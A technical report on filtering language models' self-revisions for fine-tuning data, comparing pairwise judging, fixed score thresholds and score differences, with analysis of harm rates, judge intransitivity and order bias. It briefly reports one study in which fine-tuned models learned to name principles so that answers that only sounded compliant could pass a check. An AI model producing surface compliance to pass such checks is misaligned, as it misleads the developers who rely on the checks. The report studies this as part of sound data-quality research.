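# Filtering self-revisions for training: preference over the original versus a fixed score threshold

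## What a revision filter decides

A revision filter decides whether a language model's rewritten answer is fit to use as training data. The model first answers a prompt, criticises its answer and rewrites it. The filter is needed because rewriting does not reliably improve an answer, and a model trained on bad rewrites learns to produce similar ones.

Under the pairwise rule, a judge compares the original answer with the revision, and the filter keeps the revision only if the judge prefers it. Under the threshold rule, the judge scores the revision alone, and the filter keeps it if the score reaches a fixed value, regardless of how good the original was.

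### From prompt to training set

The pipeline starts with a prompt, often one that models tend to answer badly. The model writes a first answer, the original. Under a second instruction, it writes a critique of the original's faults, usually judged against a stated principle. Under a third, it uses the critique to rewrite the original, producing the revision. A judge then reads the revision, alone or alongside the original, and decides whether to keep it. The judge may be the same language model under another instruction, a reward model (a model that outputs a number for an answer's quality) or a verifier, such as a program that checks a sum. The kept revisions are added to a dataset of prompts paired with answers. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a comparatively small body of text, then makes a model more likely to answer as the kept revisions do.

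The instructions can be short, as in *Beyond Preferences* (2026), which asks for a critique with a rationale and a list of required changes, then tells the reviser to use only that critique and not to mention the first answer. The training record holds only the prompt and the revision, so a revision that apologised for the first answer would teach the model to apologise when there was no earlier answer.

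The practice goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without people labelling harmful outputs. They wrote 16 principles and had a model critique and revise its answers to 182,831 provocative prompts four times each, using a randomly chosen principle each time. Then they fine-tuned on the revisions from every round, about 730,000 texts, along with ordinary helpful answers. The method they describe includes no check on individual revisions before training. On average, a scoring model trained on human comparisons rated the revisions more harmless but less helpful with each round, so whether a revision counts as an improvement depends on which quality is being judged.

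One of their sample chains shows what such a training set can include. A user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the original response offers tips. The first revision condemns theft and suggests food banks. The second critique describes that answer as "perfect", but the pipeline revises it anyway and changes almost nothing. According to the fourth critique, talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, and the fourth revision drops the point that theft is against the law. The method would treat all four revisions alike, although the first is clearly better than the original and the fourth is arguably worse than the third.

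Revision can still bring large gains. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of advice conversations used for training. In the last step of building the set, Anthropic's model Claude rewrote each response to fit a written statement of its intended values. The trained model misbehaved in 19% of test scenarios without this step and about 1% with it. A filter is meant to keep such gains while removing revisions that make responses worse.

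### What revision does to right and wrong answers

The harm that a revision filter could prevent is easiest to measure on questions with an answer key. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on three benchmarks: BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic word problems) and Corr2Cause (whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations). Each model answered, then reconsidered its answer with no new information. Accepting every revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

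Each question falls into one of four groups. A correct answer can stay correct or become wrong, and a wrong answer can become correct or stay wrong. Zhang derives two rates from the counts. The harm rate is the share of initially correct answers that revision turns wrong. The recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that revision puts right. Only the answers that change sides move accuracy, which gives an identity:

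accuracy change = (1 − initial accuracy) × recovery rate − initial accuracy × harm rate

The first term is the share of all questions that revision repairs, the second the share it breaks. Four of Zhang's cases show how differently the terms can balance:

| Model and benchmark | Stayed correct | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Stayed wrong | Initial accuracy | Harm rate | Recovery rate | Accuracy change (points) |
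|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 186 | 44 | 381 | 708 | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 1,005 | 44 | 130 | 140 | 79.5% | 4.2% | 48.1% | +6.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 2,767 | 40 | 96 | 367 | 85.8% | 1.4% | 20.7% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 2,762 | 159 | 122 | 227 | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | −1.1 |

Revision raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K by 25.5 points, but that net gain hid a loss. Revision corrected 381 wrong answers and overturned 44 of the 230 that were already correct, or 19.1%. The starting accuracy of 17.4% is very low for grade-school arithmetic, and Zhang counts answers that the scoring program cannot read as wrong, so some of the recoveries may be repairs to format more than to reasoning. On BoolQ, revision lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, a net loss of roughly 280 correct answers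 out of 3,270.

The two Llama models make the cleanest comparison because their recovery rates are equal, at 35.0%. The larger model's harm rate is less than a third of the smaller one's, yet it lost accuracy, because it began with 2,921 correct answers that revision could spoil and only 349 wrong ones that it could repair. Setting the identity to zero gives the break-even point: revision raises accuracy only when initial accuracy is below recovery rate ÷ (recovery rate + harm rate). At the larger model's rates that is about 87%, and it started at 89.3%. The smaller model could not have lost accuracy at any harm rate, since its 381 recoveries outnumber the correct answers it started with. A strong model therefore has more correct answers to lose from unfiltered revision, even when it spoils a smaller share of them.

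Other measurements agree, though they differ on how often revision does more harm than good. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials-science problems, self-correction by five models worsened 342 answers and improved 233. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on easy questions and 1.1 on hard ones, as expected from the identity. In 69.6% of the cases where a correct answer became wrong, the model had identified an error that did not exist. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that revision raised accuracy on every benchmark when results were pooled across models, though it helped less when a model already answered well. Even so, on the two harder benchmarks, up to 13.25% of all answers went from correct to wrong. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that one method corrected 40.8% of the wrong answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a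 2024 commercial model, and spoiled 7.5% of the correct ones, which puts the break-even point at an initial accuracy of about 84%.

The wording of the revision prompt also matters. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for reconsidering the same BoolQ answers. All five lowered accuracy on average. A neutral request to double-check did the least harm, and pressing the model to switch added more errors than corrections. Because the harm rate depends on the model, the task and the prompt, a developer cannot safely rely on a rate measured in someone else's pipeline.

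The same counts set an upper limit on what a filter could achieve. A perfect judge would keep every revision that corrected a wrong answer and restore the original wherever revision had made a correct answer wrong. With such a judge, Llama-3.1-70B would reach 93.1% on BoolQ, compared with 89.3% with no revision and 88.2% with all revisions accepted. Llama-3.1-8B would reach 46.3% on GSM8K, only 3.3 points above accepting every revision. Real judges do worse than this, and most training prompts have no answer key for measuring the gap.

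### Revising at all, and accepting the result

A developer can limit the damage by choosing which originals to revise or which finished revisions to accept. Zhang chooses which originals to revise with a small classifier, which he calls a gate, that uses the original and signs of the model's confidence to predict whether a second pass will help. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, accuracy fell to 72.3% without the gate and rose to 86.0% with it. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, accuracy was 56.1% with the gate, while accepting every revision would have given 83.7%. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory, but the second one suggests that a filter can do harm by blocking too many revisions.

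*The ART of LLM Refinement* (Shridhar, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) uses one model, the "Asker", to decide whether an answer needs revision and another, the "Truster", to choose between the original and the finished revision. With ChatGPT on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 77.7% to 82.2% after the Asker's stage and to 82.6% after the Truster's. Most of the gain came in the Asker's stage, but the Asker also supplied questions that guided the rewriting. The original and the revision reached the same result in 80% of cases, so the Truster's choice could affect accuracy only in the remaining 20%.

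An answer that wrongly passes the first check never gets revised. *Reflect* (2026) suggests this happened with models fine-tuned on the output of its own critique-and-revision method. The models had learned to mention the principles by name, and answers that only sounded compliant may have passed the check. In *CuratorKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for preparing training data, only samples that fail a quality gate are rewritten, and the rewrite must pass the same gate. Any accepted rewrite has therefore moved from failing to passing, so in this setup a fixed threshold also acts partly as a comparison with the original.

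A gate that acts before a revision is written saves compute by skipping some revisions. For a system answering users, that may be the main attraction. Someone building a training set generates each revision only once and can then judge both texts, which gives more information than the original alone. From here on, this report covers how a judge decides whether to accept a revision that has already been written.

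### Three rules and two fallbacks

Write x for the prompt, y₀ for the original and y₁ for the revision. Let s(x, y) be a pointwise score, a number the judge gives to one answer without seeing another. The rules are then:

- **Pairwise rule:** keep y₁ if a judge who sees x, y₀ and y₁ together prefers y₁.
- **Threshold rule:** keep y₁ if s(x, y₁) ≥ τ, where τ is a fixed value.
- **Score-difference rule:** keep y₁ if s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₀) ≥ δ, where δ is a set margin.

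The threshold rule tests level (how good the revision is), while the pairwise and score-difference rules test gain (how much better it is than the original). With a threshold of 7 on a ten-point scale, a revision that improves from 3 to 6 fails, while one that drops from 9 to 8 passes. The score-difference rule measures gain using the same kind of score as the threshold rule. The judge scores the two answers separately, which avoids order bias (the tendency to favour an answer for being first or second), but any error in either score carries into the difference.

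All three rules are in use. *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) applies the pairwise rule in a loop. Each revision that wins becomes the text that the next one is compared with, and the loop ends when a revision fails to win or after ten rounds. *Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) applies the threshold rule to advice conversations that Claude has rewritten using its constitution, and requires scores of at least 9 out of 10 for alignment and 8 for realism. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) uses score differences on chains of mathematical reasoning. It revises only chains that score below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and keeps a revision only if its score is strictly higher than the original's. The 0.4 cutoff selects which originals to revise, whereas τ determines which revisions to accept.

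Some pipelines use revisions without judging them. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) note in *ARIES* that not every round of revision improves the text. One of their two selection methods uses reward-model scores, but the other labels the last round's answer as better and the first as worse, which in effect assumes that recoveries outnumber harmful changes.

A rule also needs a fallback, which determines what enters the training set when a revision fails. Cayir and colleagues keep the original, so every prompt stays in the set but some answers are unrevised. Lowet and Kurzeja drop the prompt. Their 4,000 advice scenarios ended as 1,960 records, although refusals during drafting and filters on wording, such as a ban on naming real AI products, caused most of the losses. The fallback can matter as much as the rule, because rejecting a poor revision does little for the training set if a worse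 original takes its place.

A standard formula connects scores to preferences. In the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, each answer has a latent quality q, a number nobody observes directly, and the chance that a judge prefers the revision is a logistic function of the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₀) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q₁ − q₀)))

The probability of preferring the revision is 50% when the two qualities are equal, about 73% when the revision's quality is higher by 1, and about 88% when it is higher by 2. Adding the same amount to both qualities doesn't change the probability, so under this model a preference indicates only how much the revision improved on the original, not how good either one is.

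## Keeping a revision only when it beats the original

The fullest account of the pairwise rule in use comes from Refine-n-Judge, the loop that Cayir and colleagues developed at Meta to improve existing training sets. The original usually comes with the dataset. One language model, such as Llama 3.3-70B, then acts as both reviser and judge:

1. The model reads the prompt and the current answer and writes feedback on qualities such as accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and relevance.
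2. It rewrites the answer, using the feedback.
3. It reads the current answer and the revision together and picks the better one.
4. If it picks the revision, the loop starts again from there. Otherwise, or after ten rounds, the current answer goes into the training set.

The pairwise comparison in step 3 also involves scoring. The judge is instructed to mark both answers on the same criteria, add up the marks and decide from the totals. This joint scoring produces a number for each answer, as the score-difference rule does, but the judge sets both numbers with both answers in view. The same revision might get a higher total beside a weak original than beside a strong one, so a developer could not safely compare these totals with a fixed threshold or carry them over to the next round.

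### What the judge adds to the loop

Cayir and colleagues also ran the loop without a judge, so that every revision replaced the one before, and asked GPT-4 to choose between the two loops' answers. GPT-4 chose the judged loop's answer about half the time after one or two rounds, and up to 72.5% of the time after more rounds. Without a judge, later answers were often worse than earlier ones. The fifth revision beat the second in only 33% of comparisons, compared with 81% in the judged loop. When the prompt asked for a one-sentence description of summer, the unjudged answers grew wordier.

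Most of this advantage seems to come from stopping the revisions. On TULU, the public instruction dataset that Cayir and colleagues used for training, most prompts went through only one or two refinements, and in that range GPT-4's judgments showed no difference between the pipelines. A developer who stopped after one or two unjudged revisions might have done about as well on average. Selection also raises the 81% figure, because a chain reaches a fifth revision only if the judge has accepted five in a row.

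In a second experiment, Cayir and colleagues tested whether the judge would repeat its decisions by showing it each pair ten times with the positions randomised. The judge repeated its earlier verdict every time when it compared the original with the first revision. Agreement fell to 80% within the first four refinements, and was close to 50% when the judge compared the last accepted answer with the revision that ended the chain.

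At 50% agreement, a rerun would accept about half of the revisions that had ended a chain. Suppose that beyond some point every revision is as good as the text it replaces, and the judge accepts each one with probability ½. The loop would then accept one more revision on average before stopping (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1), and one chain in eight would accept three or more. These extra revisions only waste compute if they are equal in quality, but if they are slightly worse and the judge can't tell, each acceptance slightly lowers the quality of the training set.

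Even the 100% agreement at the start doesn't show that the judge was right, because a judge that always favoured the longer answer would also agree with itself every time.

### Fine-tuning on the final answers

Cayir and colleagues then fine-tuned two Llama models on TULU, which has about 78,000 examples, once with its original answers and once with the loop's final answers. They evaluated the resulting models on three benchmarks. AlpacaEval gives the percentage of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to that of an older OpenAI model. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares against a stronger model and corrects for answer length, and MT-Bench gives an average score out of ten.

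| Model | Fine-tuning data | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | None | 70.5 | 24.9 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | TULU, original answers | 79.3 | 34.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | TULU, final answers from the loop | 84.8 | 37.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | None | 85.1 | 39.4 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | TULU, original answers | 88.2 | 51.7 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | TULU, final answers from the loop | 90.5 | 54.3 | 8.6 |

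Models trained on the loop's answers did better than those trained on the originals on all three benchmarks at both sizes, though the gains were modest compared with those from fine-tuning on TULU in the first place. Some figures in the paper conflict. The 70B model's scores are 91.8 on AlpacaEval and 53.0 on AlpacaEval 2.0 in the text, but 90.5 and 54.3 in the table. The win rate over models trained on the originals is above 74% in the abstract, but ranges from 61.6% to 72.1% in the table of those comparisons. The 19% improvement on MT-Bench reported in the abstract matches the 8B model's rise from 6.3, its score before any fine-tuning. The improvement over the same model trained on the original answers is about 9%.

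These conflicts affect the size of the gain more than its direction, since all four judges preferred the models trained on the loop's answers. However, the judges were language models, and Llama 3.3-70B, which is named as an example of the loop's own judge, gave the highest win rates at both sizes. GPT-4 also scored all three benchmarks. One of the few checks against an answer key was a task that involved finding an acronym for a title, where the loop reached 81.2% accuracy, compared with 74.8% for a single fresh answer.

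In their training experiments, Cayir and colleagues also did not test a threshold rule or train a model on unfiltered revisions. Some or all of the gain could therefore have come from revising the answers, and the pairwise rule may have contributed little.

### Measuring gain from separate scores

An early version of the score-difference rule appears in work by Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, who trained a separate model, the corrector, to turn a poor output into a better one. They sampled several outputs for each prompt x, gave each output y a value v(y), and collected what they called value-improving pairs:

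(x, y, y′) such that v(y) < v(y′)

The corrector learned to produce a revision y′ from the input x and the original y. Training sampled pairs with probability proportional to exp(α(v(y′) − v(y)) + β·s(y, y′)), where v scores a text's quality, s measures how similar the two texts are, and α and β weight improvement and similarity. Pairs with a large improvement and few changes to the text were sampled most often.

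On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, each output was a short program with a value of 1 if it printed the right answer and 0 otherwise. The rule therefore kept only changes from wrong to right, whereas a threshold of 1 would also have kept changes from right to right. GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model, solved 8.57% of the problems by itself. Accuracy rose to 21.26% when the corrector rewrote every answer and to 24.22% when it rewrote only the wrong ones. The corrector therefore made right answers wrong on about 3% of the problems, or roughly a third of those GPT-Neo had solved. This is probably because a correct program could never be the starting text in a value-improving pair, so the corrector's training data had no examples of leaving a good answer alone.

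The gain over the original matters directly when training a corrector, because a corrector receives the original as input and has to improve on it. Refine-n-Judge's final answers are used for training without the originals, so a revision that greatly improves a terrible original may still be a poor answer to imitate.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Reflection-Tuning*, used a different measure of gain: how well each version suits the model that will train on it. A stronger "teacher" model such as ChatGPT rewrote the examples, and the "student", Llama 2, determined which version to keep. The student wrote no verdicts. Li and colleagues worked from its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. To choose between two answers to an instruction x, they computed a ratio called r-IFD (reversed instruction-following difficulty):

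r-IFD(x, y) = perplexity of x given y ÷ perplexity of x

They kept the answer with the lower ratio (r-IFD) and dropped the example when that was the original. This amounts to a score-difference rule that uses minus r-IFD as the score. A low ratio means the student can easily guess the instruction from the answer. Code that reverses a linked list scored 0.148, because the task is obvious from the code. The reply "Declarative sentence" scored 0.921, which is much worse, although it correctly answered a question about the type of a sentence. The rule therefore favours answers that reveal a lot about their instruction, whether or not they are more accurate.

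The natural baseline is the same group's earlier method, which kept every revision. In *Reflection-Tuning*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 7B on all 70,000 revised examples from the WizardLM dataset, and the model scored 78.88 on AlpacaEval. With selection, training on only 46,325 examples raised the score to 83.48 (another table in the later paper gives 83.21).

That comparison doesn't isolate the choice between answers, because the two models also trained on different prompts. Before the answer stage, the teacher had rewritten the instructions, and the harder version of each was selected using the student's perplexities. On 218 instructions, GPT-4 rated the model trained on selected data better 68 times and the model trained on unselected data better 53 times, with 97 ties. On a set of 1,030 instructions, the count was 329 to 267. The full method beat a version that used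 only the instruction measure by just 58 to 53, but beat one that used only r-IFD by 74 to 48, so most of the benefit may have come from choosing instructions. A model trained on randomly selected versions did worse against the full method than the model trained on every revision, so the choice of criterion matters.

Both methods are now mainly of historical interest because they relied on models that are far behind current ones. Mohsin and colleagues still apply the principle. They score each version of a chain of reasoning separately and keep a revision only if the score rises. Their judge, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, rates correctness, efficiency and coherence, and the combined score has a correlation of 0.85 with true correctness. Revision stops when the score reaches 0.6 or after five rounds, so the method combines a fixed threshold for stopping with a requirement that each revision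 improve the score. Mohsin and colleagues report that 87.8% of attempts succeeded within three rounds, but they defined success by the same judge's scores. Keeping a revision only when its score rises also tends to keep revisions that the judge has overrated by chance.

### Whether the last answer still beats the first

A loop like Refine-n-Judge compares only the first revision with the original. Each later revision has to beat the one before it. The loop therefore relies on transitivity: if B beats A and C beats B, then C should beat A.

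Transitivity holds for numbers. If each answer has one score and the loop reuses it, a chain of rising scores must end above where it started. It also holds for the underlying qualities in the Bradley–Terry model. It can fail when a judge weighs several qualities afresh for each pair. Suppose that a judge prefers whichever answer is better on two of three qualities:

| Answer | Accuracy | Completeness | Conciseness |
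|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| First revision | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Second revision | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The first revision beats the original on accuracy and completeness, and the second beats the first on accuracy and conciseness. Yet the original beats the second revision on completeness and conciseness, so two successive wins have produced an answer that loses to the original. Fixed totals would avoid this loop, since each answer's marks add up to 6. Refine-n-Judge does use totals, but its judge marks the answers anew in each comparison, so an answer's marks can change from one comparison to the next.

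*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) similarly proposes that human preferences mostly follow a consistent ranking on general qualities such as safety and truthfulness, but can form loops over particular strengths such as brevity or style. Once a reviser has fixed the factual errors, the remaining changes may be to these particular strengths.

*TrustJudge* (2025) counts a judge as circular if it prefers B to A and C to B but doesn't prefer C to A. It also counts cases where the judge calls A equal to B and B equal to C, but not A equal to C. The second pattern matters for long chains of revisions, because several changes that are each too small to notice can add up to a visible decline.

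Rates of intransitive preferences vary a good deal between judges. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared answers from three models at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4.0% to 8.5% of prompts, and the rate was highest when the three models were of similar strength. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, the rate was 21% to 23% however similar the models were. Order bias accounted for part of this, but intransitivity also occurred on prompts where swapping the order of the answers changed none of GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts. On long answers to open questions, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, found intransitivity rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) summarizes earlier research as also showing that intransitivity is common and gets worse with weaker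 judges.

Averages can hide where the loops occur. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. On average, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed a loop, but between a third and two thirds of the documents had at least one, depending on the judge and the quality judged. The second figure is much higher because eight summaries make 56 triples, and one loop is enough for a document to count. The loops clustered in a few documents, typically those whose summaries differed only subtly. For one judge, 30.4% of the triples on its worst document were loops, more than the 25% that random verdicts would produce. This clustering is the more worrying result for revision, because successive revisions of one answer also tend to differ subtly.

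None of these experiments used revision chains, and their rates don't translate directly into the chance that a final answer loses to its original. Three answers can arrive in six orders. A loop shows two wins in a row in three of them, whereas a consistent triple does so in only one. If 5% of triples were loops and the answers arrived in random order, about 14% of chains with two wins would end in an answer that loses to the original (0.15 ÷ 1.10). If 15% were loops, about 35% would. These figures would be lower with a competent reviser, who improves answers more often than chance would, but higher for late revisions, which are close to one another.

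In Refine-n-Judge, the fourth and fifth revisions beat the original in every comparison, though few chains of revisions ran that long. The fifth revision still lost to the second in 19% of comparisons, so later revisions seem more likely to be worse than an earlier revision than worse than the original.

Asking the judge to reason before deciding doesn't solve the problem. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that step-by-step reasoning made pairwise verdicts more accurate but also more often intransitive, and Xu and colleagues also saw intransitivity increase. A direct safeguard is to compare the last accepted revision with the original, which takes one extra judgment. A pipeline that makes only one revision doesn't need this check.

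### Judged revision against fresh answers

Even a sound filter can choose only among the revisions it gets. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, tested whether judges help models produce better revisions. Their benchmark, JETTS, covers mathematics, programming and instruction following, and a program can check the answers in six of its eight datasets. A judge rated and criticised a model's first answer, and the model could revise it up to nine times on the judge's advice. The judge then picked the best of all the versions, including the original.

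Zhou and colleagues compared the result with two alternatives. One was the first answer, left alone. The other was the judge's pick from ten answers that the model had written without any revision. Their measure takes the less favourable comparison:

effective improvement = the smaller of (revised ÷ first answer) and (revised ÷ best of ten)

Each term is a ratio of benchmark scores, so a value above 1 would mean revision beat both alternatives. The six judges that could write critiques averaged between 0.941 and 0.996. Revision beat one alternative or the other on various datasets, but never meaningfully beat both. With Llama 3.1 8B, which revised the most, the judge's final choice was most often the original.

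Zhou and colleagues read over 100 revisions and found that the critiques were part of the problem. Judges sometimes gave mistaken solutions high scores for being easy to follow. They also nitpicked the style of fully correct answers, which sometimes led the model to change a right answer to a wrong one.

Cayir and colleagues had found nearly the opposite. In their test, GPT-4 preferred Refine-n-Judge's final answer to the best of ten fresh answers 98.4% of the time. The different measures probably explain much of the gap. GPT-4 chose the text it preferred, and a reviser following criteria such as clarity and completeness is well placed to produce text that such a judge prefers, whereas JETTS mostly counted correct solutions. The procedures differed too, since Refine-n-Judge checks each revision before building on it, while JETTS compares answers only at the end. JETTS also sets a demanding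 standard, and its judges, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, are weak compared with current ones. Its results still give developers good reason to doubt that a judge's preference for a revision means the revision is more correct.

Newer work supports stopping early. *Contextual Drag* (2026) examines how errors in earlier attempts lead to errors in later ones. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models most prone to this, lost accuracy over successive rounds of unfiltered revision, while a majority vote over independent answers grew steadily more accurate. A filter that rejects a bad revision also keeps it out of the text that the next revision starts from. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that repeated self-revision on MalAlgoQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, yielded no new information after the first pass. It recommends using the remaining compute for independent samples or outside verification.

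## How the order of the two answers biases the verdict

The natural prompt for a revision filter shows the original first and the revision second, because the pipeline wrote them in that order. Unless someone balances the order, a judge's bias towards the second answer helps every revision, and a bias towards the first hurts every revision. Judging more prompts doesn't reduce this error. On a leaderboard, which ranks models from many comparisons, the same bias largely cancels out if each model appears first about as often as second.

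The order of the two answers can have a very large effect on a judge's score. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares judges on benchmark pairs in original, reversed and random order. Changing the order moved the score of one small judge, RRM-7B, by 46.2 points on an instruction-following benchmark.

### A fixed order as a hidden change of standard

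The Bradley–Terry model needs one more term to include order bias. Let Δ be the quality of the revision minus the quality of the original, and let b be the strength of the bias on the same scale. Then:

P(revision wins) = σ(Δ + b) if the revision is in the favoured slot

P(revision wins) = σ(Δ − b) if it is in the other slot

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function. A revision in the favoured slot wins half the time when it is worse than its original by b, while a revision in the other slot must be better by b to win as often. A fixed order therefore lowers or raises the standard for every revision by b, an amount nobody chose.

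Suppose b is 0.4, so an answer in the favoured slot beats an equally good one 60% of the time. Suppose also that a pipeline has produced 300 revisions, of which 100 are better than their originals by 1, 100 are equal and 100 are worse by 1. The table gives the acceptance rates under several protocols and the number of revisions kept, which is calculated from unrounded rates.

| Protocol | Better by 1 | Equal | Worse by 1 | Kept out of 300 | Better ones kept per worse one |
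|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call, judge without order bias | 73% | 50% | 27% | 150 | 2.7 |
| Revision always in the favoured slot | 80% | 60% | 35% | 176 | 2.3 |
| Revision always in the other slot | 65% | 40% | 20% | 124 | 3.3 |
| Random order for each pair | 72% | 50% | 28% | 150 | 2.6 |
| Both-orders rule, independent calls | 52% | 24% | 7% | 83 | 7.4 |

If the revision is always in the slot the judge favours, the judge keeps about 26 more revisions than an unbiased judge would, and about 18 of those extra revisions are no better than their originals. A developer who looked only at the number kept might wrongly conclude that the reviser was productive.

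Randomising the order stops the bias from consistently favouring one answer, so the yield returns to 150. The bias still affects every verdict, but it now favours the revision or the original at random. At b = 0.4 this adds little noise. A much stronger bias would bring every acceptance rate close to 50% even with random order, and the filter would keep good and bad revisions at almost the same rate.

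The both-orders rule asks the judge twice, with the answers swapped, and keeps the revision only if it wins both times. If the two calls are independent, its acceptance rate is the product σ(Δ + b) × σ(Δ − b). Dividing the rate for revisions that are better by Δ by the rate for those that are worse by Δ gives a simple result:

[σ(Δ + b) × σ(Δ − b)] ÷ [σ(−Δ + b) × σ(−Δ − b)] = exp(2Δ)

For Δ = 1, the filter keeps 7.4 better revisions for every worse one, however biased the judge is. A stronger bias only reduces the number of revisions kept. At b = 0.4, the filter already rejects 48 of the 100 revisions that were real improvements.

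The both-orders rule helps when the reviser often makes answers worse, but it rejects too many improvements when the reviser is reliable. Suppose that a rejected revision leaves the original in the training set, and that 10% of revisions are better by 1, 60% are equal and 30% are worse by 1. Putting the revision in the favoured slot lowers the set's average quality by 0.026 compared with keeping all the originals. Random order lowers it by 0.010, and the both-orders rule raises it by 0.031. If instead 60% of revisions are better and 10% are worse, the both-orders rule raises average quality by 0.30, random order by 0.41, and accepting every revision by 0.50.

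### How much a second call adds

The ratio of 7.4 assumes that the judge's errors in the two calls are independent, but a judge may misread a pair the same way both times. In the extreme case, where only the slot changes between calls, a revision wins both times exactly when it wins in the less favourable slot. The both-orders rule then accepts 65%, 40% and 20% of the three groups, and the ratio falls to 3.3. A developer who knew which slot the judge disfavours could get the same result from one call by always placing the revision there.

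Real judges fall somewhere between these cases, and some are probably closer to the second. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), which tests judges of edited images, separates the two sources of contradiction by also repeating the identical question. The judge Qwen3.5 reversed its verdict on 10.5% of pairs when the question was repeated unchanged and on 60.9% when the images were swapped. For a judge like this, the second call catches order bias well but catches fewer of the judge's other mistakes than it would if errors in the two calls were independent.

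The same distinction affects how to interpret the consistency test on Refine-n-Judge. Because Cayir and colleagues randomised the positions, order can't explain the judge's perfect agreement on first revisions. They describe the roughly 50% agreement at the end of the chain as random choice, but with random positions, a judge that always picked the second answer would also agree with an earlier verdict half the time.

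### Measured bias in recent judges

The size of b varies widely. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) showed three judges 1,000 pairs of news summaries in both orders and estimated each judge's order bias. All three leaned towards the second summary. Their parameter is half of b as defined here, so the values below are double their estimates. The middle columns apply the model to a revision that always comes second, ignoring ties. The last column applies the both-orders rule with independent calls.

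| Judge | b | Accepts if better by 1 | Accepts if equal | Accepts if worse by 1 | Both-orders rule, better by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.22 | 77% | 55% | 31% | 53% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.14 | 89% | 76% | 53% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.70 | 99.7% | 99% | 98% | 2% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second on 794 of the 1,000 pairs, and whichever came first on one. With a fixed order, it would have accepted nearly any revision. Random order would have hidden the bias without correcting it, since the model gives acceptance rates of 51% for better revisions and 49% for worse ones. The both-orders rule would have kept fewer than four revisions in 300. No protocol turns such a judge into a useful filter, so it makes sense to change the judge or its prompt. The prompt here allowed only a single letter, with no written reasoning before the verdict, which may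 have made the bias worse.

Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash's bias was too small to distinguish from zero. On 106 pairs, it chose the same slot in both orders, picking the second slot on 68 and the first on 38.

Other judges have the opposite bias. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, tested judges on short factual answers assembled from true and false statements. On the scale of b, Llama 3.1 8B favoured the first answer by 0.35 and Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B by 1.08, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite favoured the second by 1.30. Anand also found a first-position advantage, of 8.6 points. In some settings order hardly matters, as in a swap test that *AgentLens* (2026) describes on side-by-side reviews of coding agents, where order seemed to matter less than the difference between the agents. A value of 0.4 is therefore a plausible mild case, but nobody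 can assume the size or direction of an untested judge's bias.

### Contradiction rates on similar answers

Many tests report only how often swapping the two answers changes the verdict. The most relevant of these for revisions is SAGE, a test suite from *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Thirteen general-purpose models judged answers to 650 questions, with six answers per question and all 15 pairs shown in both orders. In the easy version, the six answers came from models of very different ability. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, which is closer to a model revising its own work.

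| Judge | Contradictory verdicts, easy pairs | Contradictory verdicts, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
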